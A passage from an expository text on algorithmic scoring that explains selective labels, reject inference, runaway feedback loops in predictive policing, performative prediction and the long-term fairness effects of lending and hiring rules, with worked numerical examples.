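Analysts often try to fill in the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared five ways of doing so on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases. Only 0.01 per cent of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or death. Steging and Zbiegień treated the outcome as unknown for these defendants and for most others who stayed in jail, including those who hadn't paid their bail.

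One of the five methods assumes that all the jailed defendants would have appeared in court, and another assumes that none would. A third drops them from the data. The fourth also drops them, but gives extra weight to released defendants with similar records. The last infers each missing outcome from the most similar released defendants. The choice of method sometimes changed a model's predictions more than the choice among three types of model did.

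Testing the models on released defendants didn't show which method was best. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 100 is perfect, all fifteen combinations of method and model scored between 9.8 and 11.5. A court could therefore report similar accuracy with any of the five methods, even though its choice could change which defendants are jailed.

Lenders have worked on the same problem for decades under the name of reject inference. Some count every rejected applicant as a defaulter. This passes on a loan officer's prejudice, because each applicant he turned away who would have repaid is recorded as a defaulter. Another method, parcelling, sorts rejected applicants into bands by score and assumes that each band defaults somewhat more often than accepted applicants with similar scores, by a margin the analyst has to choose. A third method models approval and repayment together,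 which can allow for unrecorded information if its assumptions about the unexplained part of each are right.

Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious version. They discard the rejected applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because a model trained on accepted applicants is unreliable for them, and those most like the accepted ones, because they add little new information. They then use a simple model to label the remaining applicants, keeping only the labels it predicts with confidence. Even so, they conclude that guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants has only modest potential to improve a score.

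Kozodoi and colleagues had more success using guessed outcomes to evaluate a score. Their method draws random outcomes for rejected applicants from the default risks an earlier score gave them, then calculates how well the new score would have done. It averages the results over many repetitions. Using this estimate to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profits by about 8 per cent. The randomly approved loans let the researchers check their methods against real outcomes. Most earlier studies couldn't do this and tested their methods on accepted applicants, which the researchers found gives misleading results.

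Experts' past decisions, if reliable, can fill in some missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes that where experts nearly always make the same decision, a model should treat that decision as the outcome. The proposal addresses cases that never receive a label. In New Hampshire, for instance, people accused of murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so reweighting cannot show how they would have behaved if released.

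The researchers tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. They used only the first report about each of 47,305 children, and the model predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home within two years. If staff had less than a 5 per cent chance of investigating a given kind of report, the researchers recorded the screened-out reports of that kind as having led to no placement. This made almost no difference to the model's overall accuracy, partly because few reports met that condition. In a second test, they altered the data so that staff were always right about the reports they screened out. A model trained only on investigated reports then did badly on the screened-out ones, but tests on investigated reports didn't reveal this.

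The method assumes that experts agree because they are right. But experts can agree on a mistake, as the corn judges did, and as the assessors at St George's did when they marked down foreign names. The method also records an outcome of zero for cases that experts consistently pass over. The same procedure passes on bias in the police example, but here it applies to fewer people. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the problem of shared bias for later work.

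The problem is harder in medicine, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. When a patient remains in a coma after cardiac arrest, doctors and families may withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody can know whether they would have woken. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover largely learns when doctors withdrew life support. If doctors withdrew it sooner from some kinds of patient, the model will predict worse recoveries for them.

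Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, it was unknown whether they would have recovered, because treatment was withdrawn or another fatal event, such as organ failure, occurred. At least three experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Of the other 1,068 patients, 68 per cent recovered.

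The researchers compared a model trained only on the known outcomes with one also trained heavily on the experts' estimates. When given two patients with known outcomes, one who recovered and one who didn't, each model gave the first a higher chance of recovery about 88 per cent of the time. But for patients with hidden outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' average estimate by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second model's by 5.

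The first model was far more optimistic about these patients than the experts were. It had learned from patients who mostly recovered, but doctors usually withdraw treatment from patients who look much worse. The experts may also have been too pessimistic, since they were trained in the same profession as the doctors who withdrew treatment.

The second model was, however, less accurate than the first on patients with known outcomes. Its average squared error was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model, and predicting a 50 per cent chance for everyone would have scored 0.25. It had matched the experts on the hidden cases partly by predicting a low chance of recovery for nearly everyone, including patients who had recovered.

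## How a deployed score shapes its own training data

People's decisions, such as whom to search or release, caused the gaps in the records discussed so far. Once an organisation uses a score, the score also affects what later records contain. A lender scores its applicants, lends to those above the threshold, records who repays, and retrains the model on those records. The lender then uses the new model to choose the next borrowers. This is a feedback loop, in which decisions based on a score change the data or the people that later scores are learned from.

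Some feedback loops correct themselves. If a model is too optimistic about a kind of borrower, the lender accepts them, some default, and the next model is more cautious. If the model is too pessimistic, the error can last, because the lender rejects those borrowers and doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. Likewise, police record few drug offences on streets they don't patrol.

### Drug policing in Oakland

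The best-known demonstration of a loop uses an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to American police departments. The algorithm divides a city into small squares and borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks:

predicted crime rate = background rate + a boost for each recent incident

The boost is largest just after an incident and then fades. Police receive a daily list of the squares with the highest predicted rates.

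Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, for every day of 2011. They estimated where drug use occurred by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. By that estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city. Yet some neighbourhoods with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them. The algorithm would have sent police back to those neighbourhoods, and Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

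That result shows a distorted label, like health spending, but no feedback loop, because the algorithm did not affect the crime records. Lum and Isaac then simulated a loop by adding 20 per cent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the extra crimes back into it. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other squares grew larger than it had been without the extra crimes.

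Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the researchers chose drug crime because surveys measure it independently of the police. She added that the loop doesn't depend on the survey estimates, because even if the records were representative at first, extra discoveries in targeted squares would make them unrepresentative. The loop does depend on the 20 per cent, though, which the researchers assumed and didn't measure.

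### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simplified model with one officer and two areas, A and B. Each recorded incident is a ball in an urn, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls, x, is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

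Suppose first that a visit to either area has the same chance, λ, of finding a crime. On any day,

- the chance of adding a red ball is x × λ
- the chance of adding a black ball is (1 − x) × λ

When a ball is added, the chance that it is red is xλ / (xλ + (1 − x)λ), which equals x because the crime rate, λ, cancels out. On average, the urn gains balls in the proportions it already has, so no one can tell from the new records that the old proportions were wrong.

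Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 6 red and 4 black, the final share of red has a 95 per cent chance of being between about 30 and 86 per cent. If it starts with 600 and 400, the range is about 57 to 63 per cent. The right answer is 50 per cent in both cases. A longer history makes the outcome more predictable but no more accurate, because it fixes the original imbalance more firmly. An officer who instead chose areas by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that they were alike.

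Now suppose that a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. The chance that the next added ball is red becomes

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

This is 0.476 when x is 0.5 and 0.891 when x is 0.9. It is less than x for every x between 0 and 1, so the share of red keeps drifting down. In the long run all patrols go to B, even though Area A has 48 per cent of the crime.

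However, the long-run result can take a very long time to appear. Ignoring chance fluctuations, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour needs about 300,000 recorded incidents before A's share falls from a half to a third. When two areas are this similar, the starting records matter much more to a real police department than which area eventually dominates them.

The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the model discards old incidents, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to simulate an urn in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The area with the most police records started with 609 incidents and a randomly chosen area with 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. The estimated rates of drug use differed only by about 1.6 to 1, so the first area should have received 61 per cent of patrols. Instead, its share approached 100 per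 cent over 1,000 simulated days.

### Adding crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues include these reports by giving discovered incidents a weight of w and reported ones a weight of 1 − w. Write a and b for the crime rates in A and B, with b the higher, and assume that both discoveries and reports follow those rates. On an average day, the urn gains

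- w × a × x + (1 − w) × a red balls
- w × b × (1 − x) + (1 − w) × b black balls

Only the first term in each line depends on where the officer goes. The urn settles when the share of red among the added balls equals the share already in the urn. Solving for that share gives

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ )

where s = a/(a + b) is A's true share of crime, and κ = (1 − w)(a + b) / (w(b − a)) compares the total weight of the reports with the weighted gap in discoveries. The larger κ is, the closer the patrols come to the true share.

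Take crime rates of 10 and 30 per cent, and give discovered incidents a weight of 0.8. Then s is 0.25 and κ is (0.2 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.5. The formula gives 0.75 − √(0.5625 − 0.125), which is about 0.089. Area A has a quarter of the crime and gets about 9 per cent of the patrols. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
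| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Reports help most when the areas are similar. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent and the same weight of 0.8 on discoveries, A ends up with 43 per cent of patrols, close to its 48 per cent share of crime. The complete runaway in the earlier example therefore happens only if the model learns solely from what officers discover.

The type of crime matters for the same reason. Victims usually report stolen cars, whereas officers mostly find drug possession by looking for it. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) similarly said that the output of these tools depends on whether police feed them calls for service, arrests or reported crimes.

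Crime reports can be distorted too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report, regardless of how much crime there was.

### Correcting the records

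Ensign and colleagues propose a simple fix that changes only the data the prediction software receives. When an officer discovers a crime, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the department keeps 10 per cent of the incidents discovered in A and 90 per cent of those in B.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime and officers discover 100 incidents, 90 in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 9 from each, so its records show equal crime. In general, the chance of adding a red ball becomes x × a × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one (1 − x) × b × x. The patrol shares cancel out, so the urn gains red and black balls in the ratio a to b.

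The repair throws away 82 of the 100 records in this example. A department could instead keep them all and weight each in inverse proportion to how often police visit its area, as survey statisticians have long done. For data that includes reports, Ensign and colleagues also give full weight to reports from the area the officer didn't visit, to make up for the discoveries the officer couldn't make there.

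They tested the repair on PredPol's algorithm with simulated crime in Oakland, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the repair, patrol shares varied wildly from one simulated year to the next and didn't approach the true crime rates. With it, the shares fluctuated around those rates, though still with a lot of noise.

The repair works only if police patrol every area at least sometimes, because reweighting can't recover incidents from an area they never visit. It also assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. It corrects for where police go, but not for how they behave there. If areas A and B have equal crime but officers record twice as many offences per visit in A, perhaps because they stop more people there, the corrected urn will send two-thirds of patrols to A.

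The model also assumes that crime rates never change, so patrols don't deter anyone, and it stores only the number of incidents in each area. Its goal, that an area with 25 per cent of crime should get 25 per cent of patrols, is a choice too, and a department that wanted to prevent as much crime as possible might divide its officers differently.

### When retraining settles

Loops like this are a case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) sets out the framework's main result and shows how it can fail when outcomes are missing.

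Write θ for the model's weights and D(θ) for the data that appear once an organisation uses a model with those weights. Many organisations retrain a model on the newest data, use it for a while and retrain again. The framework calls this repeated risk minimisation:

next θ = the weights with the smallest average loss on D(current θ)

The process settles if it reaches weights that are already the best ones for the data they produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it will do so if

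εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the weights change by one unit, β measures how much a shift in the data changes the direction training pushes the weights, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best weights. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the settled weights by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this is below 1.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a model has to predict the number of incidents police will record in an area each week. Police would record 10 if they ignored the model, but they patrol more when it predicts more, and each predicted incident leads them to record another half:

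recorded incidents = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

A model that first predicts 10 incidents is retrained on 15, so it predicts 15 the next time, then 17.5, then 18.75, and settles at 20. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε, here 0.5, is below 1. If each predicted incident led police to record 1.2 more, the predictions would go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep growing.

At 20, the prediction matches the records exactly, although half of the recorded incidents are due to the model's own influence. A settled model is therefore accurate about data it helped to produce, and this accuracy is weak evidence of how much crime would have been recorded in the area without the model. Valdrighi and colleagues also caution that a settled model can be far from the best available.

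The theorem requires the data to change gradually as the weights change. Thresholds can violate this condition, because a tiny change in a score can turn a refusal into a loan. The theorem also requires the organisation to see everyone's outcome.

### Retraining only on accepted applicants

A lender with selective labels can't carry out repeated risk minimisation as the theorem describes. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if the lender instead retrains only on accepted applicants, a single round can move the weights as far from the correct values as its model allows.

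The proof uses two kinds of applicant. A tenth of applicants have the feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. All of them would repay. The model has one weight, θ, which can range from 0 to some upper limit, say 5. It computes the score θ × x and predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone whose score is at least 0.

If the lender saw every outcome, the best weight would be 0. A positive weight lowers the predicted chance of repayment for those with x = −1, who make up nine-tenths of applicants and all repay. With a weight of 0, every applicant has a predicted chance of 50 per cent and gets a loan.

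But if the lender starts with any weight above 0, it accepts only applicants with x = 1, and they all repay. Raising the weight brings their predicted chance of repaying closer to 100 per cent, so retraining pushes the weight to its limit of 5. The model now gives accepted applicants a 99.3 per cent chance of repaying and refused ones a 0.7 per cent chance. The lender turns away nine-tenths of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, yet the model looks nearly perfect in the lender's records. This is an extreme case of the misleading tests on accepted applicants that Kozodoi and colleagues found.

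The applicants in this example never change, so the failure comes entirely from the missing outcomes. But the model is unusually crude because it has no constant term, so it can't represent the fact that everyone repays. The example proves that retraining on accepted cases can fail completely, but not that it often does.

The proposed remedy is to plan for the worst about people whose outcomes are missing. The lender first sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. It then trains on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and, for refused ones, on the loss

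L₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

where L₀ is the model's loss if the applicant defaults, and Δ is how much larger the loss would be if they repaid. The formula is a smooth stand-in for assuming whichever chance between l and u makes the model look worst. A model that confidently writes off refused applicants does badly on this measure, because they might have repaid.

The remedy reduces the weight for the two kinds of applicant from 5 to about 0.105, using limits of 0 and 1 because the lender knows nothing about the refused group. The weight would be 0 if the formula did not smooth the worst case. The predicted chances are then 53 and 47 per cent, very close to the correct 50 per cent for everyone. But the refused group's score is still slightly below 0, so the lender keeps refusing all of them. With a sharp threshold, a nearly correct weight can still produce the wrong decision for nine applicants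 in ten.

The lender can narrow the limits by looking at similar people it has accepted. If applicants with a credit score of 6 repay 70 per cent of the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most 10 percentage points per point of credit score, then the repayment rate for applicants with a score of 4 is between 50 and 90 per cent. The limits get tighter as successive models accept different kinds of people.

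Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a simulated credit market with 400 rounds of retraining. Their method stayed closest to the model that a lender with complete information would have reached. Reusing data from earlier models did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest accepted applicants, so keeping more records of the same kind didn't help.

The remedy's main weakness is that it relies on an assumed maximum change in the repayment rate, such as the 10 points in the example. A lender with a fixed threshold can't learn this maximum from accepted applicants, because it concerns rejected ones. In one test, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, which is a form of exploration.

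### Evidence from police patrols

Field studies of predictive policing can test parts of the loop. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. A random draw each day decided whether the algorithm behind PredPol or a police analyst chose the twenty target squares on officers' maps. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's squares as inside the analyst's, but there was also about twice as much crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

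This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did, but it is weak evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. Officers also switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so both kinds of patrol contributed to the same crime records. The trial therefore couldn't show what happens when a model retrains for years on the results of patrols it directed. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had also co-written the 2015 paper describing the algorithm.

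*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides stronger evidence of how patrols affect the records. It studies an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the crimes the software predicted, which changed the squares officers were told to patrol. The software kept computing the old list in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that would have been listed without the change.

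Sending officers to a square reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or roughly 30 per cent, and crime didn't appear to move to neighbouring squares. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but that result was only marginally significant. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes the software uses.

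The software in this jurisdiction used gunshot calls and most of the serious crimes, but not traffic incidents. Since serious crime fell by several times as much as gunshot calls rose, patrols probably reduced the number of incidents that would have sent officers back to the same squares. The loop would then limit itself, unlike the one in the Oakland simulation. The model could also make the opposite error and rate a place as safe because patrols have kept it safe, much as the early medical model underestimated the pneumonia risk of asthmatic patients. Jabri measured only how patrols affected recorded crime, not how that change affected later predictions.

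A feedback loop that limits itself can still be unfair. In and around the patrolled squares, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. Some evidence also suggested that more Black people were arrested in traffic incidents. Officers' behaviour in the squares could widen racial gaps even if the software were never retrained.

Companies have rarely released data on what the software recommended. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that examined PredPol's predictions, points out that Lum and Isaac's study didn't use any real predictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports that a 2021 investigation found the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That finding shows where the software sent police, but the original crime records alone could have produced the pattern, without a feedback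 loop.

Researchers still rely on simulations to study the long-run effects of retraining, and their results differ. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed biased patrols through feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the bias sent more officers to White neighbourhoods. A city can't assume that going back to simpler maps would avoid the loop, or that the loop would harm the same people as in Oakland.

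### Evidence from lending and house prices

Feedback loops in lending are harder to observe because nobody records the outcomes that would reveal them. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had unusually good access to an American online lending platform with automated approval and pricing. They analysed 79,251 loans from 2019, inferring borrowers' gender from their names and their race from their names and where they lived.

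If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. At one lender, loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. The lender had aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and men, so the gaps weren't deliberate. Researchers traced them partly to errors in predicted risk, which was too low for Black borrowers and too high for women.

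The errors favoured one historically disadvantaged group and harmed another. The data cover only people who received loans, at a single point in time, so they can't show whether retraining caused the errors or how the model treated the people it refused.

The error for women shows that a mistake can persist even when a lender has the evidence to correct it. The platform lent to many women and could see that they repaid better than predicted. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but American fair lending laws bar lenders from doing so. A woman and a man with the same recorded features therefore get the same prediction, however many times the lender retrains the model.

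None of this research follows a deployed credit score through repeated retraining. Valdrighi and colleagues studied retraining only in simulation. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also relies on simulation, using an artificial market where applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. The randomly approved loans that Kozodoi and colleagues analysed don't show whether the gap between refused and accepted applicants grows with each new model.

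One of the few measurements of a complete loop in a deployed system comes from Zillow, a property website that publishes an automatic estimate of each home's value. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* uses updates to Zillow's algorithm to show that the estimate affects listing and selling outcomes. Soon after a home is listed or sold, the estimates for it and comparable homes change in turn. An error could circulate this way indefinitely, but in the study's simulations disturbances faded, much as the predictions in the policing example settled at 20. Zillow has an advantage over a lender because a home with a low estimate can still sell and add its price to the records, while a refused loan applicant leaves no record of repayment.

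## How scored decisions change the people being scored

Being refused a loan can make an applicant a worse credit risk. They may have to give up a training course that would have raised their pay, or miss a chance to build a history of repayment. In the feedback loops described so far, the records went wrong because of where police patrolled or whom a lender accepted. This second kind of loop can occur even when the records are accurate, because the decisions change the people themselves. A later model that gives these people lower scores will be predicting correctly, but the difference it detects comes from earlier decisions.

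Most of the research cited here is mathematical modeling. Some models start from real credit scores, but the researchers assume, rather than measure, how much a decision changes a person's prospects.

### Expectations that come true

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) show how employers' low opinion of a group can be accurate even though the group started out no different from any other. In their model, workers decide whether to train before they apply for a demanding job. Employers can't see who trained, only each worker's test result and group.

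Suppose the job is worth 90 to any worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly from 0 to 100 within each of two groups, A and B. Trained workers pass the test 70 per cent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers fail 80 per cent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. An employer gains 1 from putting a trained worker in the job and loses 3 from an untrained one, so it gives a worker the job only if the chance that the worker trained is at least 75 per cent.

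Employers accept unclear results from group A but not from group B:

- In group A, a trained worker always gets the job and an untrained one gets it 20 per cent of the time. Training is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72, so 72 per cent of the group train.
- In group B, a trained worker gets the job 70 per cent of the time and an untrained one never does. Training is worth 0.7 × 90, or 63, so 63 per cent train.

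Among workers with unclear results, 79 per cent of group A and 72 per cent of group B have trained. Employers require 75 per cent, which lies between the two, so their experience confirms both policies. About 78 per cent of group A get the job, compared with 44 per cent of group B.

A score trained on complete records of these workers would reproduce the 79 and 72 per cent figures, and it would be calibrated for both groups. No one could tell from the records that the difference would disappear if employers accepted unclear results from everyone.

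One employer can't fix this alone, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. If a share s of employers accepted unclear results from group B, training would be worth 63 + 9s to members of that group. Accepting those results is profitable only if at least two-thirds of the group train, so about 41 per cent of employers would have to start accepting them at the same time.

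### What a hiring quota does

Coate and Loury then require employers to give the job to equal shares of both groups. Suppose group B makes up 3 per cent of workers, and it costs employers less to lower the bar for group B than to raise it for everyone else. To match group A's 78 per cent, employers must accept all of group B's unclear results and about 24 per cent of its failures. But workers who might get the job after failing have less reason to train, so the share of group B who train falls to 54 per cent. Employers must then accept more failures, and the share falls to 44 per cent, then 36, and eventually settles at 28. Employers' opinion of group B is then lower than it was before the quota, and still accurate.

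With other numbers, the quota succeeds. If the job is worth 60, and employers gain 4 from a trained worker and lose 5 from an untrained one, group B starts at 42 per cent trained and group A at 48. The same steps raise group B to 43 per cent, then 44, and so on until it reaches 48. The government could then drop the quota without undoing the gain.

As a rough rule, Coate and Loury expect a quota to end the stereotype if the test reveals little about who trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest incentives. They find that rewarding group B's members directly for getting the job is generally more reliable than a quota, because it makes training more attractive whatever standard employers set. The reward fails if employers accept nobody from the group, since no worker then expects to receive it.

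Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested both predictions experimentally. They easily reproduced the outcome in which a quota succeeds, but not the one in which it does harm, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to put extra value on sure outcomes. The harmful result may therefore be less likely than the theory suggests, though an experiment is a limited guide to how people choose careers.

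### Loans that raise or lower a credit score

Lending raises a similar problem, because a loan can leave the borrower worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose decisions change its applicants' credit scores. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points, defaulting takes away 150, and a refusal changes nothing. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p, the average change is

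75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

An applicant gains from a loan on average only if p, the chance of repayment, is above two-thirds. A bank that loses 4 on a default and earns 1 on a repaid loan, as in the earlier lending example, requires p to be at least 0.8. It therefore turns down applicants with p between 0.67 and 0.8, even though they would gain from a loan on average.

An invented disadvantaged group has 100 people, 20 at each of five chances of repaying a loan: 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

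| People who get loans | Average change in the group's score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +6.0 | The bank's own choice |
| 40 | +7.5 | Better than the bank's choice |
| 60 | +4.5 | Still a gain, but a smaller one |
| 72 | 0 | No change |
| 80 | −3.0 | The group is worse off |

A common fairness rule, demographic parity, requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. The disadvantaged group could end up in any row of the table, depending on that rate. The bank picks the rate that earns it the most overall, and if the disadvantaged group is small, that will be close to the rate it would choose for the larger group alone. The rule helps the disadvantaged group if the bank wants to lend to 40 per cent of the larger group, but at 80 per cent the bank ends up lending to many people in the disadvantaged group who will default.

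Equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among people who would repay, can also backfire. Suppose 30 per cent of the disadvantaged group have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.1 chance, while half of the larger group have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.7 chance. If the bank lends only to people with a 0.9 chance, it lends to 30 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 50 per cent of the larger one. Those loans reach 79 per cent of the disadvantaged group's repayers and 56 per cent of the larger group's. To equalise these rates, the bank may lend even less to the disadvantaged group, which already gets fewer loans.

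Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost 4 on each default, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity had about the same effect on it as maximising profit. When the bank lost 10, equal lending rates no longer lowered the average, because the bank lent less to everyone.

The scores and repayment rates in this test are real, but the result depends on an assumed gain of 75 points and loss of 150. The model also covers only one round of lending, and it assumes that a refusal does no harm and that the bank judges risk correctly. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends the group too little, and fairness rules then help in a wider range of cases.

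### When a fairer rule also helps the lender

A loan can change a borrower's chance of repaying the next one, so a lending rule that loses money at first can be profitable over time. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so that it breaks even at a repayment chance of about 0.83. Lending to an applicant with a chance of 0.8 loses 0.2 on average. If the applicant repays and their chance rises to 0.9, the next loan earns 0.4 on average. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The possible second loan is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, which more than covers the expected loss on the first.

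Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, work out when this happens. Their lender chooses how much weight, from 0 to 1, to give the refusal rate of the group it refuses most often, relative to its own losses. They simulated 500,000 applicants using the same 2003 credit data, with a loss of 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal.

When repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's credit score, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was too low, because some higher weight would have made the lender or the worst-off group better off without making the other worse off. At a weight of 0.19, the lender's threshold for Black applicants fell from a credit score of about 655 to about 580, and its threshold for white applicants didn't change. The more points repaying added, the higher the fairness weight had to be.

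The result also depends on the definition of fairness. When the lender tried to equalise the two groups' refusal rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants, who were the majority, and turned away good borrowers. Under this definition, its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

These comparisons count only the lender's results after borrowers' scores have changed. They leave out initial costs like the 0.2 in the example, so they can't show that a lender would gain overall. They also rely on assumed changes in credit scores, and on separate thresholds for each group, which the law may restrict.

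Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's accuracy can improve because its borrowers are doing worse. In one simulation, repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's score, and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, but its decisions became more accurate. Borrowers who had defaulted were now poor risks, so refusing them was less often a mistake.

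A lender that checks only the people it accepted may also fail to notice that its rule is unfair. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that this check cannot test equal opportunity, which requires groups to have equal lending rates among people who would repay. Everyone in the data received a loan, so that rate is 100 per cent in every group. In the study's simulated credit market, scores rose by one point after a repayment and fell by one after a default. An algorithm that ignored fairness left a gap of 0.38 between the groups' true rates. Three algorithms that tried to limit the gap, but measured it only among accepted applicants, left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41.

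The study's own method predicts the missing outcomes and accepts some riskier applicants to keep those predictions reliable. It reduced the gap to 0.03 but lowered the lender's reward by about 23 per cent. In a simulation of school admissions, where decisions had less influence on students' later results, no method achieved the target gap of 0.05.

### Advantages passed to the next generation

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a selection process that is fair in each generation can still produce lasting inequality. Its model has two groups of equal size, and each person is either a high or a low type, roughly meaning likely or unlikely to succeed. A college admits a fixed share of the population, taking high types first and treating the two groups alike. Most of its students become or remain high types, and each generation passes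 its types on to the next.

Suppose the college has places for 30 per cent of people, 90 per cent of its students end up as high types, and low types who don't attend stay low. If one group starts with 10 per cent high types and the other with 40 per cent, the gap in the model narrows from 30 percentage points to about 25 after one generation and takes five generations to fall below 15. Both groups eventually settle at 27 per cent high types, but the gap lasts longer the more the college helps its students.

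Chance can also create a gap between identical groups. With 100 people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged about 10 percentage points. Such gaps close again on average and are much smaller in large populations.

A small change to the model makes the gaps permanent. Pokharel and colleagues assume that people in the leading group who miss out on college have a slightly better chance of becoming high types, for instance because successful members of their group help them find work. If this advantage is 3 percentage points, the share of high types settles at about 35 per cent in the leading group and 20 per cent in the other. If it is 15 points or more, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places.

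In the model, chance determines which of two initially identical groups gets ahead, and an accurate admissions score would then measure a real difference in merit. A simulation where ability varied continuously produced a similar pattern. The size of the group advantage was not estimated from data, so the model shows how a lasting gap could arise but doesn't explain any particular gap.

### When many institutions use the same score

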